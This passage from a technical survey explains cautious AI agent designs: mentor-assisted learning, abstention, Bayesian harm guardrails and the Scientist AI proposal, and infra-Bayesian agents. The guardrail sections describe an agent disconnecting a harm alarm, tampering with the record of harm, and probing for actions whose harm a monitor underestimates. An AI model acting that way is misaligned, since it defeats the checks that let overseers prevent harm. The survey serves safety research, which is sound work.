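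This works only if knowledge transfers between nearby states. The formal assumption, local generalization, is that copying the mentor's action from another state raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states, for some constant L. The learning algorithm limits how many wrong predictions the agent makes, and the threshold ε limits how much each one can raise the chance of catastrophe. If L = 1 and ε = 0.001, a hundred wrong predictions add at most 0.1 to the expected number of catastrophes.

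Limiting the added risk also limits the lost reward. An irreversible error can lose at most the rewards of all T steps, so if the total added risk is small, the expected loss is at most about T times that risk. If n numbers describe a state, the algorithm keeps the added risk to about T^(−1/(2n+2)). Multiplying by T gives a regret of about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the number of questions grows with the same exponent. Both are sublinear, so regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question go to 0 as T grows. Regret here compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows a separate path, so early disasters count against the agent.

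The exponent is close to 1 unless n is small. The table sets all constants to 1 and ignores logarithms:

| Dimensions, n | Exponent | Share of steps with a question, T = 1 million | Steps until the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 0.833 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 0.955 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.995 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask less often. But it is hard to avoid needing many answers, because they have to cover the space of possible states. With one answer every tenth of a unit, a line of length 1 needs ten answers, a square needs a hundred and a ten-dimensional cube needs ten billion. Starting the agent with a dataset of the mentor's past decisions could remove the need for many of these questions. The agent could also ask less if the states that actually occur vary in only a few ways, even if each is described by many numbers.

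### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or too slow to answer. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. At each step the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to be beneficial at one fully familiar input, the origin, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Rewards change by at most L per unit of distance. The agent sees the reward for committing only when it commits.

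The first impossibility result is about agents that are not cautious. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. Suppose that committing at distance d gives a reward of 1 − d, and that the distance is 2 with probability one half, 4 with probability one quarter, 8 with probability one eighth and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average distance and the expected loss from a single blind trial are both infinite.

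The second result shows where caution fails. Suppose the agent will act 1,000 times and every input is at a distance of 1,000. Committing might always give a reward of 1, or it might give −999. A single trial would show which, but the agent would lose 999 in the bad world, while never trying would forgo 1,000 in the good one. As in Heaven or Hell, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does have sublinear regret. It draws a ball around the origin with a radius of ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps, and always abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small cubes and commits in each cube until committing there proves harmful even on the most favourable reading of the evidence. So the agent is optimistic inside the ball and pessimistic outside. It can experiment inside because, with L = 1, a single mistake there adds little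 more than 14 to the regret.

The guarantee requires inputs that are independent draws from one fixed distribution, an abstain option that is safe everywhere, and known values for L and the amount of noise in the rewards. The regret is then on the order of

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (probability that an input is outside the ball).

With constants set to 1, the first term falls below T after about 24 million steps in one dimension, but in ten dimensions the number of steps required has about 390 digits. The second term is the benefit the agent may miss by always abstaining on distant inputs, and it shrinks slowly if such inputs are common.

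The radius also grows with T, so an agent with a longer time horizon accepts larger single losses. Liaw and Plaut point out that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable, since a long enough future makes up for any finite loss. A death or a permanent loss of control can't be made up for this way, and they suggest studying inescapable states instead.

### What each form of caution costs

The most obvious drawback of asking for help is that it takes a mentor's time. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor as the number of systems grows. The number of interruptions matters as well as the total number of questions. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Ryan Hoque and others in which the learner began asking for help when its estimated error passed one threshold and kept asking until the error fell below a lower one. The person answered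 more questions in total but was interrupted fewer times.

The guarantees also depend on how safe the mentor is. If a mentor has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the chance of surviving 100,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000, and an agent with no regret only matches that. Plaut and colleagues say that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid the application. A pessimistic imitator likewise learns to repeat its mentor's mistakes at about the same rate as the mentor.

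A mentor may not need to be highly skilled, as long as they are careful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* cites a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which an agent eventually earns optimal reward with help from a mediocre mentor. The mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The result assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses.

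An agent that relies on distance needs a measure that separates safe states from dangerous ones. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped between those sizes, a measure based on size alone would still put the two spots close together, and the agent would apply what it learned from the harmless one to the dangerous one without asking for help. The theorem requires a measure that puts them far apart. The agent must know the exact distance from its present state to the nearest relevant example, though not how the measure works. Supplying that distance would take a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The pessimistic imitator needs no distance measure, but one of its models has to match the mentor exactly.

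## Blocking actions by a cautious estimate of harm

Asking for help requires a mentor, and a fully pessimistic agent assumes the worst case for all its rewards, including those unrelated to safety. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a design that is pessimistic only about harm. An agent proposes actions to achieve whatever goal it has. A separate program, called a guardrail, estimates the probability that each action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a limit.

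Harm here can be any event that either happens or doesn't. The designers don't need to write a rule that defines it, but they do need data that carry information about it. Bengio and colleagues leave collecting such data to future work.

They explain the estimate with a committee of wise people whose theories of the world all fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote misses a danger if the right member is in the minority, but the highest probability of harm that any member gives is always at least as high as the right member's. Since real theories are not equally credible, the guardrail also considers each theory's weight, which is its current probability given the data.

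### A bound for independent data

In the easier case, every observation is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm that theory assigns to the proposed action. It then takes the harm probability from the theory with the highest product as its estimate. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some finite number of observations, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list with a positive starting weight and that no two theories are identical.

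The proof relies on the true theory eventually becoming and remaining the most probable. From then on, a theory with a smaller weight can have the highest product of weight and probability of harm only if it gives a higher probability of harm than the true theory does.

Suppose the true theory has a weight of 0.6 and gives a 5% chance of harm, while a rival with a weight of 0.1 gives 80%. Multiplying each weight by its chance of harm gives 0.03 and 0.08, so the guardrail uses the rival's 80%. This excess caution decreases as evidence accumulates. If more data cuts the rival's weight to 0.01, its product drops to 0.008 and the estimate falls to 5%.

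The theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes. Early on, the true theory might have a weight of 0.1 and give a 50% chance of harm, while a rival with a weight of 0.9 gives 10%. The rival has the higher product of weight and harm probability (0.09 against 0.05), so the guardrail's estimate is 10%, a fifth of the true probability.

### A bound for changing data

An agent's behaviour changes as it learns, which changes the data it collects, so the true theory may never become the most probable. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the pessimistic imitator's rule, which drops theories whose weight is small compared with more probable ones. A higher α drops more theories. The guardrail's estimate is the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory.

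| | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.70 | 1% |
| Theory 2 | 0.25 | 2% |
| Theory 3 | 0.05 | 60% |

With α = 0.01, the guardrail keeps all three theories and its estimate is 60%. With α = 0.1, it drops Theory 3 and the estimate is 2%. The weighted average is 4.2%. If the limit were 3%, a guardrail with α = 0.1 would therefore allow an action that a guardrail using the weighted average would block.

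If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem's bound holds at every step and for every possible action at once: the estimate is never below the true probability of harm. An agent therefore can't get around an exactly computed guardrail by proposing actions until it finds one whose estimate is too low.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no cutoff. The bound is the highest product of a theory's weight and its harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's starting weight. If δ and that starting weight are both 0.01, one theory with a weight of 0.5 and a 0.1% chance of harm raises the bound to 500%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%.

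### Why the true theory seldom drops out

Like Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, this bound relies on the true theory's weight being unlikely to fall far. Suppose the true theory gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, a rival gives it 90%, and each starts with a weight of 0.5. Heads lowers the true theory's weight to 0.36, and tails raises it to 0.83. The reciprocal of the weight moves from 2 to either 2.8 or 1.2, which are equally likely, so its expected value stays at 2.

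This balance holds in general. Each observation multiplies the reciprocal by the observation's average probability across all theories, divided by its probability under the true theory. Averaging this ratio over possible observations means weighting each one by its probability under the true theory, which cancels the denominator. The remaining probabilities add up to at most 1, so the reciprocal never rises on average. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

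Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal of the true theory's weight to the price of a share with no expected profit. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, a buyer could profit on average by waiting to sell at that level. The weight therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value.

That limit is close to the best possible. Suppose the true theory starts with a weight of 0.1 and assigns a 1% probability to the first observation being a 1. Its only rival assigns that outcome a probability of 100%, and the two theories agree about all later observations. If the first observation is a 1, the true theory's weight falls to about 0.0011 and stays there.

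### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated bandit with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten possible features each arm has. A hidden list marks some features as valuable, and an arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has. Each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists, updates them after every pull, and tends to pick arms with higher expected rewards.

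An episode lasts up to 25 pulls, but the bandit explodes if any single reward exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the best arm's mean reward, averaged over random episodes, or about 4.12. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

| Valuable features | Chance of explosion per pull | Chance over 25 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
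| 2 | 1.7% | 35% |
| 3 | 13% | 97% |
| 4 | 45% | nearly 100% |

The experiment covered 10,000 episodes, several limits on the acceptable probability of harm, and four guardrails:

- The product guardrail used the rule for independent data, although these data were not independent.
- The plausible-set guardrail used the rule for changing data, with various values of α.
- The averaging guardrail used the weighted average over all theories.
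- The cheating guardrail used the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know.

If a guardrail rejected every arm, the episode ended.

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths when the limit was 10%, because small risks add up. An agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls would have a 93% chance of an explosion.

With α near 1, the plausible-set guardrail relied on little more than the single most probable theory. It rarely rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent. Raising α increased rewards up to a point, but with a 10% limit, rewards began to fall at high α because explosions cut episodes short. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so deaths and rewards were both low. The product guardrail was similarly conservative.

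The situation at the first pull helps explain the extreme caution. All the lists start with equal weight, so the rule keeps about 1/α lists, which is ten at α = 0.1 and all 1,024 once α is below about 0.001. One of the 1,024 lists marks every feature as valuable. When the rule keeps that list, a 10% limit rules out any arm with more than two features, and in 57% of episodes every arm has more than two. The averaging guardrail would accept arms with up to four features, and 99% of episodes have at least one such arm.

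The theorem applies only at that cautious end, where α is small. The true list starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. If α is above about 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee.

At middling values of α, the plausible-set guardrail performed much like averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The test favored averaging because the simulation drew the hidden list with the same probabilities as the agent's starting weights, so about 5% of the pulls that the average rates at 5% would cause an explosion. Outside a simulation, nobody can count on accurate starting weights. If the true theory has a weight of only 0.01 and makes disaster certain, while every other theory makes the action safe, averaging puts the risk at only 1%.

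Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk, using an agent that pulled arms at random with no guardrail and no explosions. At larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The overestimates came mostly from safer actions, where they matter less.

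### When the record of harm fails

A guardrail learns about harm from records, which can be wrong. Suppose a chemical plant's guardrail learns from a leak alarm. Under one theory, harm means any leak, and under another it means only a leak that the alarm records. While the alarm works, both theories fit the data equally well, however much there is. If the alarm fails to record a leak, the evidence favours the theory of recorded harm, and the theory of actual harm can lose most of its weight.

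Now suppose the agent proposes to disconnect the alarm. Under the theory of actual harm, which has a weight of 0.1, the chance of harm is 50%. Under the theory of recorded harm, which has a weight of 0.9, it is zero. The weighted average is 5%, so a guardrail that applies a 10% limit to the average would allow the action. A guardrail that keeps both theories and applies the limit to the higher estimate would reject it.

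Bengio and colleagues show that as α approaches 0, the probability that both theories remain in the set for as long as the record is sound approaches 1. If the theory of actual harm treats tampering with the record as harmful, the guardrail can then reject the first attempt to tamper. The argument resembles Cohen and Hutter's case for pessimism about what a reward measures, but here the agent may still have an incentive to tamper.

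The protection can end the first time the alarm fails. If the alarm breaks by accident and misses several leaks, the theory of actual harm may drop out of the set, and the guardrail would then not block an action that causes another silent leak.

### From the theorem to Scientist AI

A real guardrail would need weights for theories detailed enough to describe the world, and a fast way to find the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. In an Alignment Forum post introducing the work, also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a co-author agreed that obtaining such a Bayesian oracle is the hard part. Neural networks could estimate the weights, but the theorem doesn't cover errors in those estimates, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose harm the networks underestimate.

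*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the predictor as a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own. One component generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. A checker without goals would have no reason to approve a dangerous action on purpose. Besides serving as a guardrail, the system is also meant to help scientists and to help researchers develop more powerful AI safely. Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

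*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that if a guardrail must be as intelligent as the untrusted system it oversees, there is little reason to use that system.

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues described a more formal design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor is trained on data that separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

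Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with withholding it. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. An increase in p from 0.01% to 0.1% raises the log-odds by 2.3, while an increase from 10% to 11% raises them by only 0.11, although it adds about eleven times as much probability. A threshold of 1 would block an answer that caused the first increase and allow one that caused the second. The rule assumes that withholding is safe.

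This guardrail is less pessimistic than the 2024 version because it uses the predictor's overall probability of harm, which approximates an average over theories, rather than the highest probability under any plausible theory. Its caution has to come from a low threshold and from the uncertainty already included in the average. The 2024 safety theorem bounds the probability of harm under the true theory, while the 2026 theorem measures harm by the ideal Bayesian probabilities given the data, so the newer theorem doesn't help if the data contain too little information about a hazard.

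What it addresses is the risk that training produces a predictor that hides danger in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by their training error, and prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. To argue that R is tiny, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and a real network could make thousands of such errors because of one mistaken belief, for example that flattery is harmless. Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

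Small risks can accumulate here as they did in the bandit. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, the total rise would be 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate check on the risk of the whole deployment.

### Guardrails in 2026

The 2026 design has no experimental results yet. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes blocking other systems' harmful actions as a future use, and LawZero's research page lists no paper presenting a working guardrail. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate the design's main components at scale.

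Guardrails that enforce written rules are more developed. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a program that checks a language model's proposed actions, such as issuing a refund, against policies written in the proof language Lean. A proof guarantees that the program allows only actions the policy permits. In the experiments of *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), agents without guardrails broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of runs. Guardrails prevented all of these violations without making the agents less useful. These guardrails need no Bayesian oracle, but they can't block a harmful action that their rules permit.

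## Planning for the worst when no hypothesis is exactly true

The guarantees for Cohen and Hutter's agent, the pessimistic imitator and the Bayesian guardrail all require the truth to be one of the system's hypotheses. An agent in the real world probably can't meet this requirement, because its surroundings include people and machines that may be as complex as it is, and it is part of the world it has to predict. An exact model of all this would take more computation than the agent has. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, add that any family of distributions containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large.

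### When the truth is missing

A Bayesian agent that keeps to one policy eventually predicts its observations accurately if it gives the true world a positive prior probability. This guarantee no longer holds if the agent rules out the true world from the start. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who assumes that a sequence of coin flips comes from one coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the forecaster puts the probability of heads at (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the forecast settles near one half, which is wrong but tolerable.

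Now suppose the sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The forecast is about two-thirds heads after every run of heads and about one-third heads after every long run of tails, in each case just as a longer run of the opposite outcome begins. It swings between these values forever.

An agent's hypotheses can also all be false when it interacts with other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an example in which Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against every strategy in the class may not belong to the class itself. If Bob uses a strategy like that, he is doing something Alice didn't consider possible. Finding a broad, natural class that includes the learners that do best against its members is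 an open problem.

The usual alternative is to assume nothing about the world and seek a guarantee of doing as well as the best strategy on a fixed list. Kosoy and Pathak note that such guarantees are hard to obtain beyond supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. In bandit problems they can be impossible if the list is infinite.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

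Another option is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Diffractor and Vanessa's 2020 posts, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, set out this approach and give the example "every other bit is a 0". This can be true however complicated the remaining bits are. The hypothesis corresponds to the set of all probability distributions in which the specified bits are always 0.

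*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies the idea to traffic lights. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema. The average number of trips is constant, but the split depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights. A hypothesis can therefore specify the average total without specifying the split.

Suppose the residents make 1,000 trips a day. If the lights delay each driver by 10 seconds on the beach road and 30 on the cinema road, the worst case is that every trip is to the cinema, for a total delay of 30,000 seconds. If the delay is 20 seconds on both roads, the total is 20,000 seconds whatever the residents choose. The planner can guarantee that total without a model of their tastes.

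The lower expectation of a payoff f over a set of distributions Ψ is its worst average:

lower expectation of f = minimum of E_μ[f] over all distributions μ in Ψ.

Suppose a pessimistic agent knows only that an event's probability is between 0.2 and 0.7. It assigns a value of 0.2 to a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, and 0.3 to a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. It values the pair at 1, because together the bets always pay 1. The individual values add up to only 0.5 because each assumes a different worst case, a probability of 0.2 for the first bet and 0.7 for the second. The agent would pay up to 0.2 for the first bet but would want at least 0.7 to sell it. With a single known probability, the two prices would be equal.

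Sets of probabilities have a long history outside AI, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism applies them to agents that learn and act over time. Its agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value. Cohen and Hutter's agent takes the minimum across world-models, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent takes it within each incomplete hypothesis and can then take a weighted average across hypotheses.

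For example, suppose one hypothesis, with a weight of 0.95, guarantees a score of at least 0.6 for action A and 0.5 for action B. Another, with a weight of 0.05, allows any outcome, so it guarantees only 0 for both. The weighted scores are 0.57 for A and 0.475 for B, so the agent picks A. If the agent had instead taken the minimum across the two hypotheses, both actions would have scored 0.

Gelb uses a betting game to show what an open hypothesis can protect against. Each of two yes-or-no questions has an even chance of either answer, and Omega, a skilled predictor, chooses which one to ask. A right answer wins $1.10, a wrong answer loses $1, and the player may decline. A Bayesian player who treats Omega's choice as unrelated to the player's own mistakes expects to gain 5 cents. But the player has a three-quarters chance of being wrong on at least one question, and Omega can ask that one,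 so the player actually loses 47.5 cents on average. An agent that leaves Omega's method of choosing open includes this possibility in its set, so every bet has a negative lower expectation and the agent declines.

### Why updating needs an offset

An agent that assumes the worst case can make a sensible plan and then abandon it after an observation. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". It could be in either of two environments. In Copy, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

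| | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the flip** | | | |
| Plan always to say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Plan to match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **After heads, without an offset** | | | |
| Say "tails" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **After heads, with an offset** | | | |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 + 0 | 0.25 + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.25 + 0 | 0.25 |

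Before the flip, the better plan is always to say "tails". Once the coin lands heads, an agent that looks only at the remaining payoffs has no reason to prefer either answer. The offset restores the preference by including what each environment would have contributed if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

Formally, the agent stores pairs (λμ, b) instead of plain distributions, where μ is a distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is the offset. The value of a payoff f under a pair is λE_μ[f] + b. After an observation, the agent keeps only the part of λμ consistent with it and adds to b the expected payoff from the outcomes the observation ruled out. It then rescales all the pairs together, which doesn't change the ranking of the options. If there is only one pair, the offset is the same for every option and the procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian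 updating.

The offset makes an agent take account of payoffs it can no longer receive. Without the offset, new information could change the agent's preferences and lead it to abandon its own plan. The agent also has to know what it would have done in the branch that didn't happen.

### Learning an incomplete hypothesis

Kosoy's robust bandits, which she first called imprecise bandits, show what an agent can learn from hypotheses of this kind. One hypothesis holds throughout, but the agent doesn't know which. In each round the agent picks an arm, and an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the hypothesis allows for that arm. The adversary can take the whole history into account. Over T rounds,

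regret = T × V* − the agent's expected total reward,

where V* is the highest worst-case value of any arm under the true hypothesis. The agent is therefore compared with someone who knows the hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. This is a weaker standard than the best arm in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of multi-step problems in which regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

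Several incomplete hypotheses can be true at once. If an event's probability always stays between 0.5 and 0.6, it also stays between 0.2 and 0.7. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis will earn, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Here, a bet on the event would guarantee about 0.5 instead of 0.2. At least one hypothesis must still be true, but only as a partial description. A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true but guarantees less.

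Kosoy proved that regret grows roughly as √T for hypotheses that place linear constraints on the outcome probabilities. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear.

Appel and Kosoy also obtained √T regret in robust Markov decision processes, where the agent moves between states and the adversary influences each move. An earlier bound grew faster, with T^(2/3), but depended less on the number of states, so the new bound is lower only when T is large enough. With ten states, two actions, comparable reward scales and all constants set to 1, that takes about 20 million episodes. Their algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

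Kosoy and Pathak found a case that a computer can handle in polynomial time. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis places linear constraints on the average outcome. In the simpler version of their algorithm, the agent repeats four steps:

1. It keeps a region of average outcomes that its experience suggests are possible. The region starts small.
2. It scores each arm by the worst outcome for that arm inside the region, and plays the arm with the highest score for a block of rounds. If the region contains no outcome for some arm, it plays that arm instead.
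3. If the average outcome of the block falls inside the region, the agent has earned about as much as the score promised, or more.
4. If the average falls outside, the agent enlarges the region to include it.

The agent is pessimistic about what a hypothesis leaves open. But a region that is too small omits some bad outcomes, which makes the agent optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It can tolerate the resulting surprises because the region needs enlarging only about log T times in T rounds. This version's regret is about T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from the researchers' notes, reduced it to about √T, which for a million rounds is 1,000 instead of 10,000. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

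Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. Finding the best arm is then hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best arm is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard.

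None of these guarantees protects an agent from irreversible mistakes. Each bandit round and each episode of the robust decision processes starts afresh, so a bad choice does only limited harm. If pulling one arm could destroy the agent, its optimism about the hypotheses might lead it to pull that arm. Infra-Bayesian pessimism deals with world-models missing from the agent's list of hypotheses, but a designer who also fears permanent harm needs another safeguard, such as a mentor.

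### The 2026 test

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent stores only the extreme points of each set, which are enough to find the minimum, and compares a finite list of candidate policies. Given a single pair, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four ordinary two-armed bandits.

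They then tested the infra-Bayesian agent on a bandit whose reward probabilities could change at every step, within known limits. Arm 1 gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. In its worst case, the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, for a regret of 0.3 per step. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5 per step, but one with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep choosing arm 2 even if arm 1 gave more reward for a long time, because past rewards in this setting don't help predict the next one.

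Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, and took both when it was below. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the test involved no learning and only checked how it handles predictors.

The most informative test was a "trap bandit" with two arms. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of giving −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky, but used ordinary probabilities for which arm was which. The Bayesian agents started with a fixed probability that the world was risky.

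| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These Bayesian agents always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. With the wrong prior, a version that explored by acting on randomly drawn hypotheses did little better, and its catastrophe rate was 64.5%.

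When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the correct prior, without needing that prior. When most were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times higher, at 39.6. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull in a safe world, so this regret equals 99 pulls of the worse arm. Once the agent identifies the better arm, it avoids that arm and so never gathers the evidence that would show the arm is safe.

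The regret figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Under these conditions, always pulling the arm with the higher usual reward has a regret of 960 in a risky world, and always avoiding it has a regret of 40 in a safe one. Avoiding it has the lower average regret only if more than 4% of worlds are risky.

Every agent in the trap bandit had the true world among its hypotheses, so the experiment tests a badly wrong prior rather than a missing hypothesis. A catastrophe only subtracted reward, and the agent could continue afterward. The implementation handles only problems with an unchanging state, finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that regret still grows linearly with time. In the trap bandit, they measure regret against a policy that knows the true world, which is a stricter standard than V*.

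### Hypotheses that stop predicting

In universal artificial intelligence, the theory behind AIXI, some hypotheses are incomplete for another reason. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts what the agent will observe, and some programs stop producing predictions after a finite history. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them. The probabilities these programs give to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1.

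In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter compare two readings of the missing probability. It could be the chance that the agent dies and receives no more reward, or it could represent complete ignorance about what happens next, so that any continuation is possible. Under the second reading, the hypothesis becomes a set of distributions, and taking the lower expectation means assuming the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings give the same value, because the worst continuation gives zero reward forever.

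They can differ when 0 is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t), so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If a stop means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If a stop means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. This adds 2/3, which makes always taking action 2 worth 4/3 and therefore the better choice.

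If every reward is below 0, an agent that expects a reward of 0 from death has a reason to seek death. Under the ignorance reading, the lower expectation assigns the lowest reward to the missing probability, which removes this incentive.

Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They also don't think ignorance by itself justifies assuming the worst. Another approach, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on universal prediction, ignores programs that have stopped and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. In the example, always taking action 2 would then be worth 2, three times its value when the missing probability is treated as a chance of death.

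## Pessimistic reward estimates in language model training

Developers often train language models to maximise the output of a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate a response. The main unknown is the reward, because each score is only an estimate of that rating.

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses that people have compared. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance that the person prefers A. Developers can then use reinforcement learning to change the language model so that it produces higher-scoring responses. They can also leave the model unchanged and use best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

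### How optimisation finds overrated responses

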